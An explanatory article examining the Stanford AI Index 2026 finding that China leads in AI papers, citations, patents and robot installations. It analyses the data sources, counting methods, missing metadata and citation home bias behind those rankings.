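# China's lead in AI papers, citations, patents and industrial robots in Stanford's AI Index 2026

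## What the AI Index 2026 said about China

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) has produced the AI Index, a yearly report on artificial intelligence, since 2017. It gathers data on research papers, new models, investment, jobs, law and public opinion, among other topics. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out on 13 April 2026. One of its main findings is that "China leads in publication volume, citations, patent output, and industrial robot installations", while the United States still produces more top-tier AI models and higher-impact patents.

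That sentence is in the second of fifteen "top takeaways", under the heading that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence given is that the best models from the two countries have swapped first place several times since early 2025, and that in March 2026 the top model from the American company Anthropic led by only 2.7%. China's four leads are listed after this, and none of them measures how well a model performs. The chapter on research and development has a bolder claim, that "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development". The counts don't support a claim that broad, and the same chapter includes the caveat that publication volume "is not a measure of research quality".

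### Who makes the Index and who pays for it

The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. A small staff at Stanford writes it under a steering committee of academics and industry experts. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International co-chair the committee. Some members work at companies whose products the Index covers, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

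Some of the money comes from the same industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024), the institute's page for the 2024 edition, lists five supporting partners: Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the data company Quid. For the 2026 edition, a third-party wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), lists the same five and the Indian technology company Infosys. Individual contributions can be modest. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a grant of $78,000 from September 2021.

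Stanford HAI calls the Index independent. None of the funders supplies the data on papers, patents or robots, where China leads. The ties to Google and OpenAI would matter most for the count of notable models, since those two companies released the most in 2025, but an outside group chooses the models.

The Index has a large audience, which helps explain why a single sentence from it can be widely repeated. According to Stanford HAI (2025), the previous year's edition received 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September 2025.

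### Where the numbers come from

The comparison draws on four outside sources. Data on papers and citations come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. Patent data come from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide patent database. Robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The list of notable models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks them by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation rates. The Index relies on this list when it credits the United States with more "top-tier" models.

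For papers and patents, the Index team picks out the AI-related entries from raw records and assigns them to countries, so its choices affect the results. For robots it reprints the IFR's figures, and for models it relies on Epoch AI's selection.

| Measure | Leader in the 2026 edition | Data from | Who selects the items | Period described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | China | OpenAlex | AI Index | 2024 |
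| Share of citations | China | OpenAlex | AI Index | 2024 |
| Granted patents | China | PATSTAT | AI Index | 2024 |
| Industrial robots installed | China | IFR | IFR | 2024 |
| Notable models | United States | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | 2025 |
| Citations to patents | United States | PATSTAT | AI Index | 2010–2024 |

### Papers, patents and robots

The Index counts many kinds of written research as papers, or publications, including journal articles, conference papers, books, dissertations and preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal review by other experts. It covers only those in English. A citation is a reference from one paper to another, so a paper that fifty later papers list among their references has fifty citations. Researchers commonly read citations as a sign that others found the work useful, although they also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone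 else does.

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. An inventor or company applies to a patent office, which grants the patent if it approves the application. In the Index's sentence about China, "patent output" means granted patents, not applications. Patent law and standards differ between countries, so a grant in one may not mean the same as a grant in another. Stanford HAI asks readers to interpret its patent charts with caution for this reason.

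The claim that American patents have higher impact rests on "forward citations", the citations a patent receives from later patent filings. Stanford HAI uses them as a stand-in for influence but concedes that researchers dispute how well they track real technological impact.

The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the IFR's definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable" and multipurpose manipulator that moves along three or more axes and can be fixed in place or mobile. A typical example is the jointed arm that welds car bodies on an assembly line. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026), which republishes the series, explains that a machine is reprogrammable if software can change what it does without physical changes, and multipurpose if mechanical changes can adapt it to different tasks.

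This definition does not mention AI, and an arm that repeats one fixed movement all day qualifies if it can be reprogrammed. Stanford HAI includes robots as "one form of AI's economic integration", so the figure is best read as a measure of factory automation, some of which uses AI. It also counts only robots installed during the year, so a country that automated its factories long ago may have many robots in use but install few new ones.

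### Counts, shares, rates and influence

A country can lead in patents by count, share, rate per head or influence. The count is the number of patents, and the share is that number as a percentage of the world total. The rate per head divides the count by population to show how much a country produces for its size. Influence depends on what happened to the patents afterwards, for instance how often later patents cited them.

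Suppose that the world consists of three invented countries, which together receive 1,000 patents in a year.

| | Northland | Eastland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 20 million | 1 million |
| Patents granted (count) | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Share of world total | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Patents per 100,000 people | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Later citations to these patents | 900 | 1,200 | 150 |
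| Citations per patent | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Each country leads in patents by a different measure. Northland has the most patents and the largest share. Southland has a sixth as many as Northland but by far the most per head. Eastland leads in influence, since its patents attract the most citations both in total and on average.

The country with the highest count in a given year also has the highest share, but a country's count and share can move in opposite directions over time. If Northland received 660 patents the next year while the world total rose to 1,200, its count would grow by 10% but its share would drop to 55%.

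According to the AI Index 2026, China receives the most AI patents, South Korea receives the most per person, and American patents have the most forward citations. China's leads in papers and robot installations are also based on totals, not adjusted for population.

Citations are a sign of influence, but the Index compares each country's share of all citations to AI papers, which tends to rise with the number of papers a country publishes. In the example, Northland collects 40% of all citations even though its average patent draws far fewer than Eastland's. Readers therefore cannot infer from a lead in citation share whether the typical Chinese paper has more influence than the typical American one.

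### Three dates in one finding

The Index appeared in April 2026, but most of what it reported about China describes 2024. Patent records reach the databases late, so 2024 was the latest year Stanford HAI could use. Its publication counts also end in 2024. The robot figures stop there because the most recent annual IFR report available to the Index team covered installations in 2024. The IFR reviews its older figures each year and sometimes corrects them, so the number for a given year can differ slightly between editions of the Index.

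The count of notable models covers 2025, and the comparison of model performance runs to March 2026, so a single takeaway combines evidence from three different dates. The leads in papers, citations, patents and robots all predate February 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American one, so they cannot reflect any effects of its success. The patent data lags further because offices take time to examine applications, and many patents granted in 2024 cover inventions from earlier years.

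Stanford HAI has since issued a revised edition with updated counts of notable models, but the sentence about China is the same in both.

### What earlier editions reported

China held all four leads before 2026. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that China had briefly passed the United States in AI journal articles in 2004 and retaken the lead in 2017. In 2020 China also overtook the United States for the first time in its share of citations to AI journal articles. The United States kept a clear lead in cited conference papers, which matters because much important AI research appears at conferences.

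Later editions reported much the same. Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024) named the United States as the leading source of top models. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) repeated this and added that China "continues to lead in AI publications and patents". The 2026 economy chapter reports that China "continues to install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined".

The percentages in the 2021 edition are not directly comparable with those in the 2026 edition, although the direction of the trend is consistent. The Index has used OpenAlex only since 2025, and the 2021 edition, which credited the publisher Elsevier and the database Microsoft Academic Graph among its contributors, reported journal and conference papers separately.

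This history fits poorly with Stanford HAI's account at the launch. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), published the same day, said under the heading "The Lead Evaporates" that the United States had for years outpaced every other region in AI, including in research and citations, and that China now appeared to have nearly erased any American lead. That is a fair summary of model performance, although the 2025 edition had already found the two countries near parity on major benchmarks. But the 2021 edition had reported five years earlier that China had taken the lead in journal articles and in citations to them.

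### How the press presented it

*China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists all four leads in its opening sentence. It reports the narrowing gap between models in the third paragraph, and the American advantages in top models, patent impact and spending only in the fifth. The article is accurate in substance and covers both sides of the comparison, though it omits South Korea's first place in patents per person and refers to "citation counts" where the Index compares shares. Its slant comes mostly from the order, since someone who reads only the headline learns that China is ahead but not where it is behind.

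English-language outlets elsewhere gave the four leads less prominence. AIhub, a non-profit site about AI research, repeated Stanford's takeaway almost word for word in *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), with the American strengths first. The newsletter China Innovation Watch left the four leads out of its headline, *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, though the article calls robotics the field where China's lead is most pronounced.

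Larger American outlets often covered other parts of the Index. In the coverage collected on Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, The Hill wrote about the gap between expert and public views of AI, and The Washington Post wrote about how much more excited the Chinese public is about AI than the American public. The Associated Press did cover the rivalry, citing the Index in a September 2026 article about China closing the technology gap with the United States. That description implies that China is still behind, which is true of the number of notable models but has not been true of AI patents or robot installations for years.

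## China's share of AI papers

Stanford HAI counted 257,890 AI papers published in 2024, 6.3% more than in 2023 and about two and a half times as many as in 2013. China had 17.8% of them, more than any other country. Europe as a whole had 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. But the largest category, at 39.3%, was "unknown", which covers papers whose authors' countries are missing from the database. These figures are the same in the April and revised editions.

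Because two in five papers are not assigned to a country, 17.8% is a poor guide to how much AI research comes from China. China's ranking is more reliable than the percentage because of how the Index team finds papers and credits them to countries.

### How the Index team finds AI papers

OpenAlex has records of more than 260 million research works. Most of its data came from the Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the databases behind the 2021 edition of the Index. A deep learning model sorts the works into about 4,500 topics, using their titles, abstracts, journal names and citation links. The Index team takes the English-language works that OpenAlex places in computer science and uses a second program, the CSO Classifier, to pick out those about AI.

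CSO stands for Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics that an algorithm built from 16 million publications. AI covers 2,369 of these topics. The classifier first searches a paper's title and abstract for topics mentioned by name. It then finds topics described in other words by using word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Finally, it drops topics that don't fit with the rest and adds broader ones, so a paper on one type of neural network can also count as machine learning.

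This procedure classifies papers by topic, regardless of how new or important they are. An article that applies a standard image-recognition program to photographs of road surfaces counts the same as one that introduces a new kind of model. By this test, 40.9% of computer science papers in 2024 were about AI.

The procedure also looks only at computer science. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* acknowledges that this may leave out papers from other fields, such as the social sciences, that use AI methods. It is unclear whether this helps or hurts China in the ranking.

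About 124,000 of the 2024 papers are journal articles, 62,500 are preprints and 62,000 are conference papers. The text accompanying Stanford HAI's chart gives the journal share as 62.8%, but the number in the chart works out to 48%.

### The effect of counting only English

The Index leaves out papers that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, so it understates their total output. By contrast, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose data appear in Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), counts papers in both English and Chinese.

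In earlier years OpenAlex did not separate the two languages well. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated a strange pattern in OpenAlex's records for all fields of science. China's output rose sharply until it matched that of the United States in 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial databases, showed steady growth over the same years.

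The cause was the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. It supplied around 60–70% of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, but almost none by 2016. OpenAlex had labelled these papers as English because it identifies a paper's language from the title and abstract, which Chinese journals often translate into English. When the researchers checked a sample of CNKI papers labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese.

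Zheng and colleagues found that, from 2016 onwards, China's English-language output in OpenAlex is almost identical to that in the two commercial databases. The distortion therefore doesn't affect the Index's result for 2024, but it does make the start of the Index's series, which begins in 2013, a bad baseline. Stanford HAI dates the steady rise in China's share from 2016, the year the false decline ended.

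### How a paper gets a country

The Index team assigns papers to countries by the location of the authors' institutions, so a paper by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts towards the American total. OpenAlex takes the institutions from the paper itself or infers them from an author's recent publications. A paper counts once for each country represented, however many of its authors work there.

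If a paper has two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, the Index counts it once for the United States and once for China. Under the main alternative, fractional counting, the authors share a single credit, so the United States receives two-thirds and China one-third. The US government's statistics on scientific publishing use fractional counting, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *S&E publications, by selected country and rest of world* (2026) explains.

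Whole counting favours countries whose researchers are often in the minority on international teams. With enough joint papers, it can produce a lead that fractional counting would not show:

| Ten invented papers | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 papers with all authors in China | China 4 | China 4 |
| 3 papers with all authors in the US | US 3 | US 3 |
| 3 papers with two US authors and one Chinese author | China 3, US 3 | China 1, US 2 |
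| Total | China 7, US 6 | China 5, US 5 |

The choice matters because the two countries often work together. China was the top partner in AI research for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

Because the Index counts joint papers more than once, the countries' counts should add up to more than the number of papers. Yet the shares add up to exactly 100%, so the team seems to have divided each country's count by the sum of all counts. That would explain why the unknown share is 39.3% in the chart of countries but 37.3% in the chart of world regions, where joint papers are split differently. If so, the proportion of papers with at least one author in China is slightly higher than 17.8%. China has at least 45,800 papers and the United States at least 18,800.

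### India, the United States and the split by sector

On this count, India had a larger share of AI papers than the United States in 2024, at 7.55% against 7.29%. It also led in the 2023 data, by 9.22% to 9.20%. The 2024 gap is roughly 700 papers. That is far too small to show which country published more, because around 100,000 papers have no country assigned. The two countries would swap places if India's share of those papers were 0.7 percentage points lower than the American share.

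China's lead over the United States is much wider, with 2.4 times as many papers. But China has about four times as many people, so the United States still publishes more AI papers per person.

Universities wrote just over half of the AI papers in both countries. The sector figures leave out papers with unknown affiliations:

| Sector, 2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 54.7% | 50.9% |
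| Industry | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Government | 25.1% | 24.7% together with nonprofits |
| Nonprofits | 2.2% | (included above) |

Companies play a larger role in AI research in the United States than in China, and government institutions play a smaller one. The gap between the two countries' companies is modest in papers, but papers are a weak indicator of industrial research, since companies build nearly all notable models.

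These figures are not comparable with those in the previous edition, in which Stanford HAI attributed 84.5% of Chinese AI papers and 75.6% of American ones to academia. The share from Chinese universities is very unlikely to have fallen 30 percentage points in a year. The difference more likely comes from a change in how institutions are assigned to sectors, perhaps together with the growing number of papers that have no affiliation.

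### Papers with no known country

In principle, the papers of unknown origin could change the ranking. If all of them came from the United States, the American share would be 46.5% and China's would stay at 17.8%. If they all came from China, its share would be 57%.

Neither extreme is plausible. China leads the United States by 10.47 percentage points, and papers of unknown origin make up 39.25% of the total. To erase China's lead, the American share of those papers would have to exceed the Chinese share by about 27 percentage points (10.47 ÷ 39.25 ≈ 0.267).

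China has 29.2% of the AI papers with a known country, and the United States has 12.0%. If China also had 29.2% of the papers whose country is unknown, the United States would need about 56% of them to match China's total. Even if China had none of them, the United States would need 27%, more than double its share of the papers with a known country.

The reason so many papers have no country listed also makes such a skew unlikely. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) examined 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers and found that those published from 2024 onward were much less likely to have affiliations in OpenAlex. In the September 2025 version, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had an institution attached, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. In Walden, a new version released that November, the figure for 2025 fell to 54%.

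Much of the loss came from the publisher Elsevier. In Walden, only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution recorded. Elsevier and Springer Nature do not share affiliations through Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit information about their articles. Wiley does, and its coverage remained stable. Jahn also suspects technical faults in OpenAlex, because Elsevier's older articles lost affiliations in the new version too. He warned users of his library's publishing dashboard not to rely on its data from 2024 onwards.

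Jahn's sample covers journals in all fields, so it cannot show how many of the missing AI papers are Elsevier's. It also can't explain the 20.7% of papers that were already unknown in the Index's 2023 data. But a publisher's failure to pass on affiliations affects its authors wherever they work, and there is no obvious reason why it would affect American papers more than others.

Some evidence suggests that missing data causes Chinese papers to be undercounted more than most. *Beyond openness (2025)* found that 68% of the articles from Chinese journals in OpenAlex had affiliation text and only 44% had an institution that OpenAlex had identified. Many of these articles are probably in Chinese, which would exclude them from the Index, so the finding applies only in part. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which missing institution data left China notably underrepresented.

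In the 2023 data, unknown papers made up 20.7% of all AI papers but received only 7.5% of the citations, while the United States had 9.2% of the papers and 13.0% of the citations. These figures suggest that the unknown papers that year did not resemble typical American ones. The group has nearly doubled since then, and the added papers may differ from the earlier ones.

### Why China's share seems to have fallen

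The previous edition gave China 23.2% of AI papers in 2023. Read at face value, the drop to 17.8% would mean that China published about 10,000 fewer AI papers in 2024 while the world total grew. The shares of Europe, India and the United States fell as well, and so did that of the rest of the world. Almost the entire change disappears once the unknown papers are set aside:

| | All papers, 2023 | All papers, 2024 | Known country, 2023 | Known country, 2024 |
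|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

The last two columns are calculated from the shares in the two editions. China's share of papers with a known country was the same in both years, and the American share rose slightly. Stanford HAI says the rise in papers with no known country probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. However, it also says the United States lost 3 percentage points of publication share, and does not mention that the missing data could account for the loss. The published American shares in the two editions differ by only 1.9 points, so the team may have revised its number for 2023.

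The older figure also appeared in coverage of the new edition. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers produced 23.2% of AI publications and 20.6% of citations. The first figure is for 2023, from the previous edition, and the second is for 2024, from the new one. The article also gave the previous edition's figure for China's share of AI patents. China ranks first in publications with either figure, but a reader who later finds the correct 17.8% could easily mistake the difference for a sudden decline.

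### Other counts of AI papers

OECD.AI, the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also draws on OpenAlex but uses fractional counting, which divides credit for a joint paper among countries. It includes papers that OpenAlex tags as AI or machine learning, without the Index's second classifier. Hung (2025) used this data in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* and found that China's share rose from 29.6% in 2023 to 33.1% in 2024, the year in which its share in the Index appeared to fall. The American share in 2024 was about 11.2%. China's lead therefore does not depend on counting joint papers in full for each country, and it is wider on this measure than in the Index, at about three to one.

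For 2025, Hung gives provisional shares of 35.9% for China, 12.0% for the United States and 9.8% for India. The United States is ahead of India, which is another reason to doubt the Index's order for those two. China's share in this data fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, while OpenAlex was losing its CNKI papers, so at least part of that fall is probably an artefact.

Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, also used OpenAlex but counted only journal-style articles on AI with at least one known country. Like the Index team, he counted each country once per article. For 2025, he found that China's share of articles was roughly twice that of the United States, a smaller lead than Hung found.

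These counts use the same database as the Index, so they test its definitions and counting rules but not its underlying records. A broader count, in a Chinese white paper, put China's 2024 output at 273,900 AI publications, or 29% of the world total, according to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). That is more than the Index counts for the whole world, so the white paper must define AI far more broadly, include more languages, or both. Its percentage still almost matches China's 29.2% share of the Index's papers with a known country. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that China's true share is nearer to 29% than to 17.8%.

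*DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*, a report that Times Higher Education covered in July 2025, found that China published more AI research in 2024 than the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. In Hung's figures for 2025, China also leads the other three combined, by 35.9% to 27.2%. In the Index, China's share is slightly smaller than that of the United States and Europe combined (17.8% against 18.3%), but the Index counts the whole continent as Europe. China ranks first among countries in all of these counts, but its size relative to the West depends on the method.

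All of these counts include only published research. Hung suggests that the American share has declined partly because AI researchers have moved from universities to technology companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, paper counts understate American research, and correcting for missing affiliations would not fix this.

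## China's share of citations and of the most-cited papers

According to Stanford HAI, Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. China ranks first among countries, but its lead over the United States is smaller in citations (1.6 to 1) than in number of papers (2.4 to 1).

Neither edition has a chart of these shares. Both mistakenly refer readers to a chart of papers by world region, which contains no citation data. Stanford HAI plans to publish complete results for all countries by the end of 2026 on its Global Vibrancy Tool, a website for comparing national AI activity. Until then, readers have to ask the Index team for the numbers.

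The AI Index team groups papers by year of publication, so the 2024 shares presumably cover citations to papers published in 2024. Those papers had at most two years to be cited, so their ranking may still change.

### Citations per paper

Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers compares its average paper with the average AI paper in the database. A result of 1 means the two receive the same number of citations.

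| 2024 | Share of citations | Share of papers | Citations relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20.6% | 17.8% | 1.16 |
| Europe | 19.5% | 11.1% | 1.76 |
| United States | 12.6% | 7.3% | 1.73 |

By this measure, the average American or European paper receives about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one. China leads in total citations because it publishes far more papers.

All three are above 1 partly because papers with no known country pull the overall average down. The number of these papers does not distort the comparison between China and the United States, since the world totals cancel out when one country's result is divided by the other's. But a difference in which papers are missing for each country could distort it. The table covers only papers with a known country, and these may not be typical of a country's full output.

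There is some sign that the papers missing affiliations aren't a random sample. The American share of papers fell by about a fifth between the 2023 and 2024 data, from 9.2% to 7.3%, while the American share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%. If papers had lost their affiliations at random, both shares should have fallen by about the same proportion. The missing papers probably had few citations, which would inflate the American average number of citations per paper. China's average may be inflated too.

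American papers probably do receive more citations on average, but the figure of 50% is rough. Suppose that the papers with no known country received no citations at all, and that China wrote 29.2% of them, the same as its share of papers with a known country. For the Chinese and American averages to match, the United States would need to have written 27% of them. That is unlikely, because it has only 12% of the papers with a known country.

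### The 100 most-cited papers

An average can hide a lot, because a handful of AI papers collect thousands of citations while most collect few. Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and counts how many have authors in each country:

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

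The United States still has more of the most-cited papers than China, but its lead has shrunk from 31 papers to 5. The American advantage per paper published is larger among the most-cited papers than it is on average. About one in 410 American AI papers from 2024 made the most-cited list, compared with one in 1,100 Chinese papers.

A lead of five papers is small enough that it could depend on details of the method. According to the appendix of the revised edition, Stanford HAI took the 150 most-cited papers of each year from OpenAlex and cut them to 100 by "careful review", without giving the criteria. It also assigned organisations to the countries where they have their headquarters. A paper from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing would therefore count as American, and one from a Chinese company's lab in California as Chinese.

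As in the count of all papers, every country with an author on a paper gets full credit. The ten places in Stanford HAI's chart had a total of 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024. China's count rose by seven and Australia's by twelve. Some of China's gain may therefore come from an increase in joint papers. China's count barely changed before 2024, so it did not rise to match the American decline from 2021 to 2023.

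Part of that decline may come from American companies leaving research unpublished, which may also have lowered the American share of all papers. Industry alone produced 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. American firms such as Google have been among the main contributors to the list.

China does better in a broader group of highly cited papers. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* covers the AI articles that OpenAlex ranks in the top 10% by citations for their year. China had overtaken the United States in its share of these articles by 2022, the latest year covered. The Index's top 100 is far more selective, at about the top 0.04% of a year's AI papers. China's lead in the broader group is compatible with the American lead in the top 100, because a country that publishes a great deal can have the most papers in the top 10% even if its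 average paper is cited less.

The United States also leads in total citations by another count. The white paper covered by Yicai used data from the Nature Index, which tracks papers in selected high-quality journals. In 2024, the United States had 42.9% of the citations to AI papers in top journals and China 40.2%. The gap was much wider in 2020, when American papers had 302,200 citations and Chinese papers 144,800. China's large lead in the AI Index thus depends on including thousands of papers in less selective venues.

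### Hong Kong's 15 papers

Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Hong Kong had 15 papers in the 2024 top 100, the third-highest number, and three of its universities are among the 15 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart of leading contributors. Whether China or the United States leads the top 100 may depend on how one counts Hong Kong's papers.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, adds Hong Kong's 15 papers to the mainland's 41 and puts China first with 56, ahead of the United States with 46. That sum counts any paper with authors in both places twice, and researchers in Hong Kong often work with colleagues on the mainland.

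If mainland authors contributed to all 15 of Hong Kong's papers, the combined total would still be 41. The exact number could be anywhere from 41 to 56 based on the published totals. Finding it requires the list of individual papers, which Stanford HAI keeps in a separate spreadsheet linked from the appendix. China and Hong Kong together would pass the United States if at least six of Hong Kong's papers had no mainland author. With exactly five such papers, they would tie.

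### Home bias

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country. They know it better, meet its authors at seminars and may want to please colleagues who will review their grant applications. Home bias is the share of citations to a country's work that come from home, minus the share expected from the country's size. If a country writes 20% of the world's papers, about 20% of the citations to its work would come from home by chance. If 50% actually do, its home bias is 30 percentage points.

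Stanford HAI warns of home bias in patent citations but not in paper citations, where it could inflate China's share. The main evidence that it does inflate China's share comes from *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025), which traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 top English-language journals across 20 fields of science. The study divided the credit for papers with authors in several countries.

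Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, while American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States. After subtracting each country's share of world publications, Qiu and colleagues found a home bias of 42.3 points for China and 15.9 for the United States. Every country in their sample had some home bias, but China's was by far the largest overall and the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. It had grown from 28.5 points for articles published in 2000. Adjusting for geographic distance and language did not make it smaller.

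"Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations" corrects the rankings by reducing citations from within each country to the number expected from the country's size, leaving foreign citations unchanged. After this correction, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In citations per article it fell from 14th to 20th, as its average dropped from 39.7 to 23.0.

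These ranks cover science as a whole rather than AI, and they include only journal papers, not conference papers. But the correction gives a rough idea of how much home bias could affect the Index's figures. It is equivalent to removing 42.3% of China's citations and 15.9% of America's. Applied to the 2024 AI shares, it would cut China's from 20.6% to 11.9% and America's from 12.6% to 10.6%, so China would still lead narrowly. The lead would disappear if China's home bias in AI were about 48.5 points, which is possible given how steadily the overall figure was rising.

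### Is China's home bias really so large?

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a network of about 45 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and shuffled the citations at random ten times, preserving each paper's number of references and citations and the publication years at both ends of each citation. The shuffled networks show how often researchers would cite their own country if they had no preference for it.

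More than half of the citations to Chinese papers came from China, and the share was rising. The expected share was rising too, because the number of Chinese papers was growing. Deng and colleagues found that the ratio of the actual share to the expected share had been falling for about 15 years. It was still above 1, so some home bias remained, but it was low compared with the ratios for the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany.

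Much of the disagreement arises because Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share from the actual share, whereas Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. The two methods can rank the same countries differently, as the figures from *Paper tiger?* show. The expected shares and ratios below are calculated from that paper's published results.

| | Actual home share | Expected home share | Difference | Ratio |
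|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |

China has the largest bias when it is measured by subtraction, but India and Iran have larger biases when it is measured by division. Division makes large countries look less biased, because a country that writes half the world's papers cannot have a ratio above 2, even if it never receives a citation from abroad. China's ratio is likely to fall as its share of papers grows, even if its researchers don't change their habits, so the decline that Deng and colleagues found is weaker evidence of growing openness than they suggest. China's ratio in this table is still twice the American one, so the choice of method cannot be the only reason for their result. They also used a wider range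 of journals and assigned each paper to its first author's country.

A second objection is that citing one's own country is often reasonable. If Chinese groups lead in some area of computer vision, other Chinese researchers working on it should cite them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that neither a high home share nor their own measure can separate this from favouritism. The objection is especially strong in AI, where China produces about 29% of the papers with a known country, twice its expected share in the table. Qiu and colleagues have some evidence, however, that not all home citations are justified. When a paper came from a country with a strong home bias, the domestic papers citing it were less likely to be on the same topic than the foreign papers citing it.

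A high home share can also result from foreign researchers overlooking Chinese work. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, an earlier study of chemistry by the same three researchers (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), found that articles by Chinese chemists received only half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. After controlling for quality, they still received 28% fewer. Suppose a Chinese article deserves 50 citations from home and 50 from abroad, but foreign researchers leave out 28% of theirs. It then receives 36 from abroad, and its home share rises from 50% to 58% without any extra citations from China.

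The pattern extends beyond chemistry. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022 and modelled citations between cities, allowing for distance and how much each city publishes. Researchers in most countries favoured domestic work and cited American research more than the model predicted. They cited Chinese research less than predicted, although the gap had narrowed. Chinese researchers were far more inclined to cite American papers than the reverse, and American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones.

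If foreign researchers undervalue Chinese work, *Paper tiger?* overcorrects, because it removes China's extra domestic citations without adding the missing foreign ones. China's corrected rank of fourth is best treated as the low end of a range, with its uncorrected rank of second as the high end.

### Leading journals and conferences

The journal a paper appears in is another sign of its quality, and one that does not depend on later citations. China also leads on this measure across the sciences as a whole. The 2026 Nature Index ranks it first for papers in selected journals, followed by the United States and Germany, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026). China led in five of seven subject areas, including physical and applied sciences, and the United States led in health and social sciences.

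China's output in the Nature Index grew by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, the fastest growth among the top ten countries. Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings* notes that the index had expanded its coverage and revised its method, so comparisons with earlier editions need care. Over a longer period, the American share of authors in the top 5% of journals fell from nearly 58% in 1980 to about 24% by the early 2020s, according to NBER's *China’s Rise in Global Research* (2026). But Deng and colleagues found that the United States still publishes the most in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, with China second.

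None of these rankings is specific to AI, so the large machine learning conferences are a better guide to AI research. Two of the most prestigious are NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose reviewers judge papers without seeing the authors' names. At NeurIPS in 2025, 2,152 papers had a first author working in China and 1,810 had a first author working in the United States, according to figures from The Economist that MUFG reproduces. No other country had more than 244.

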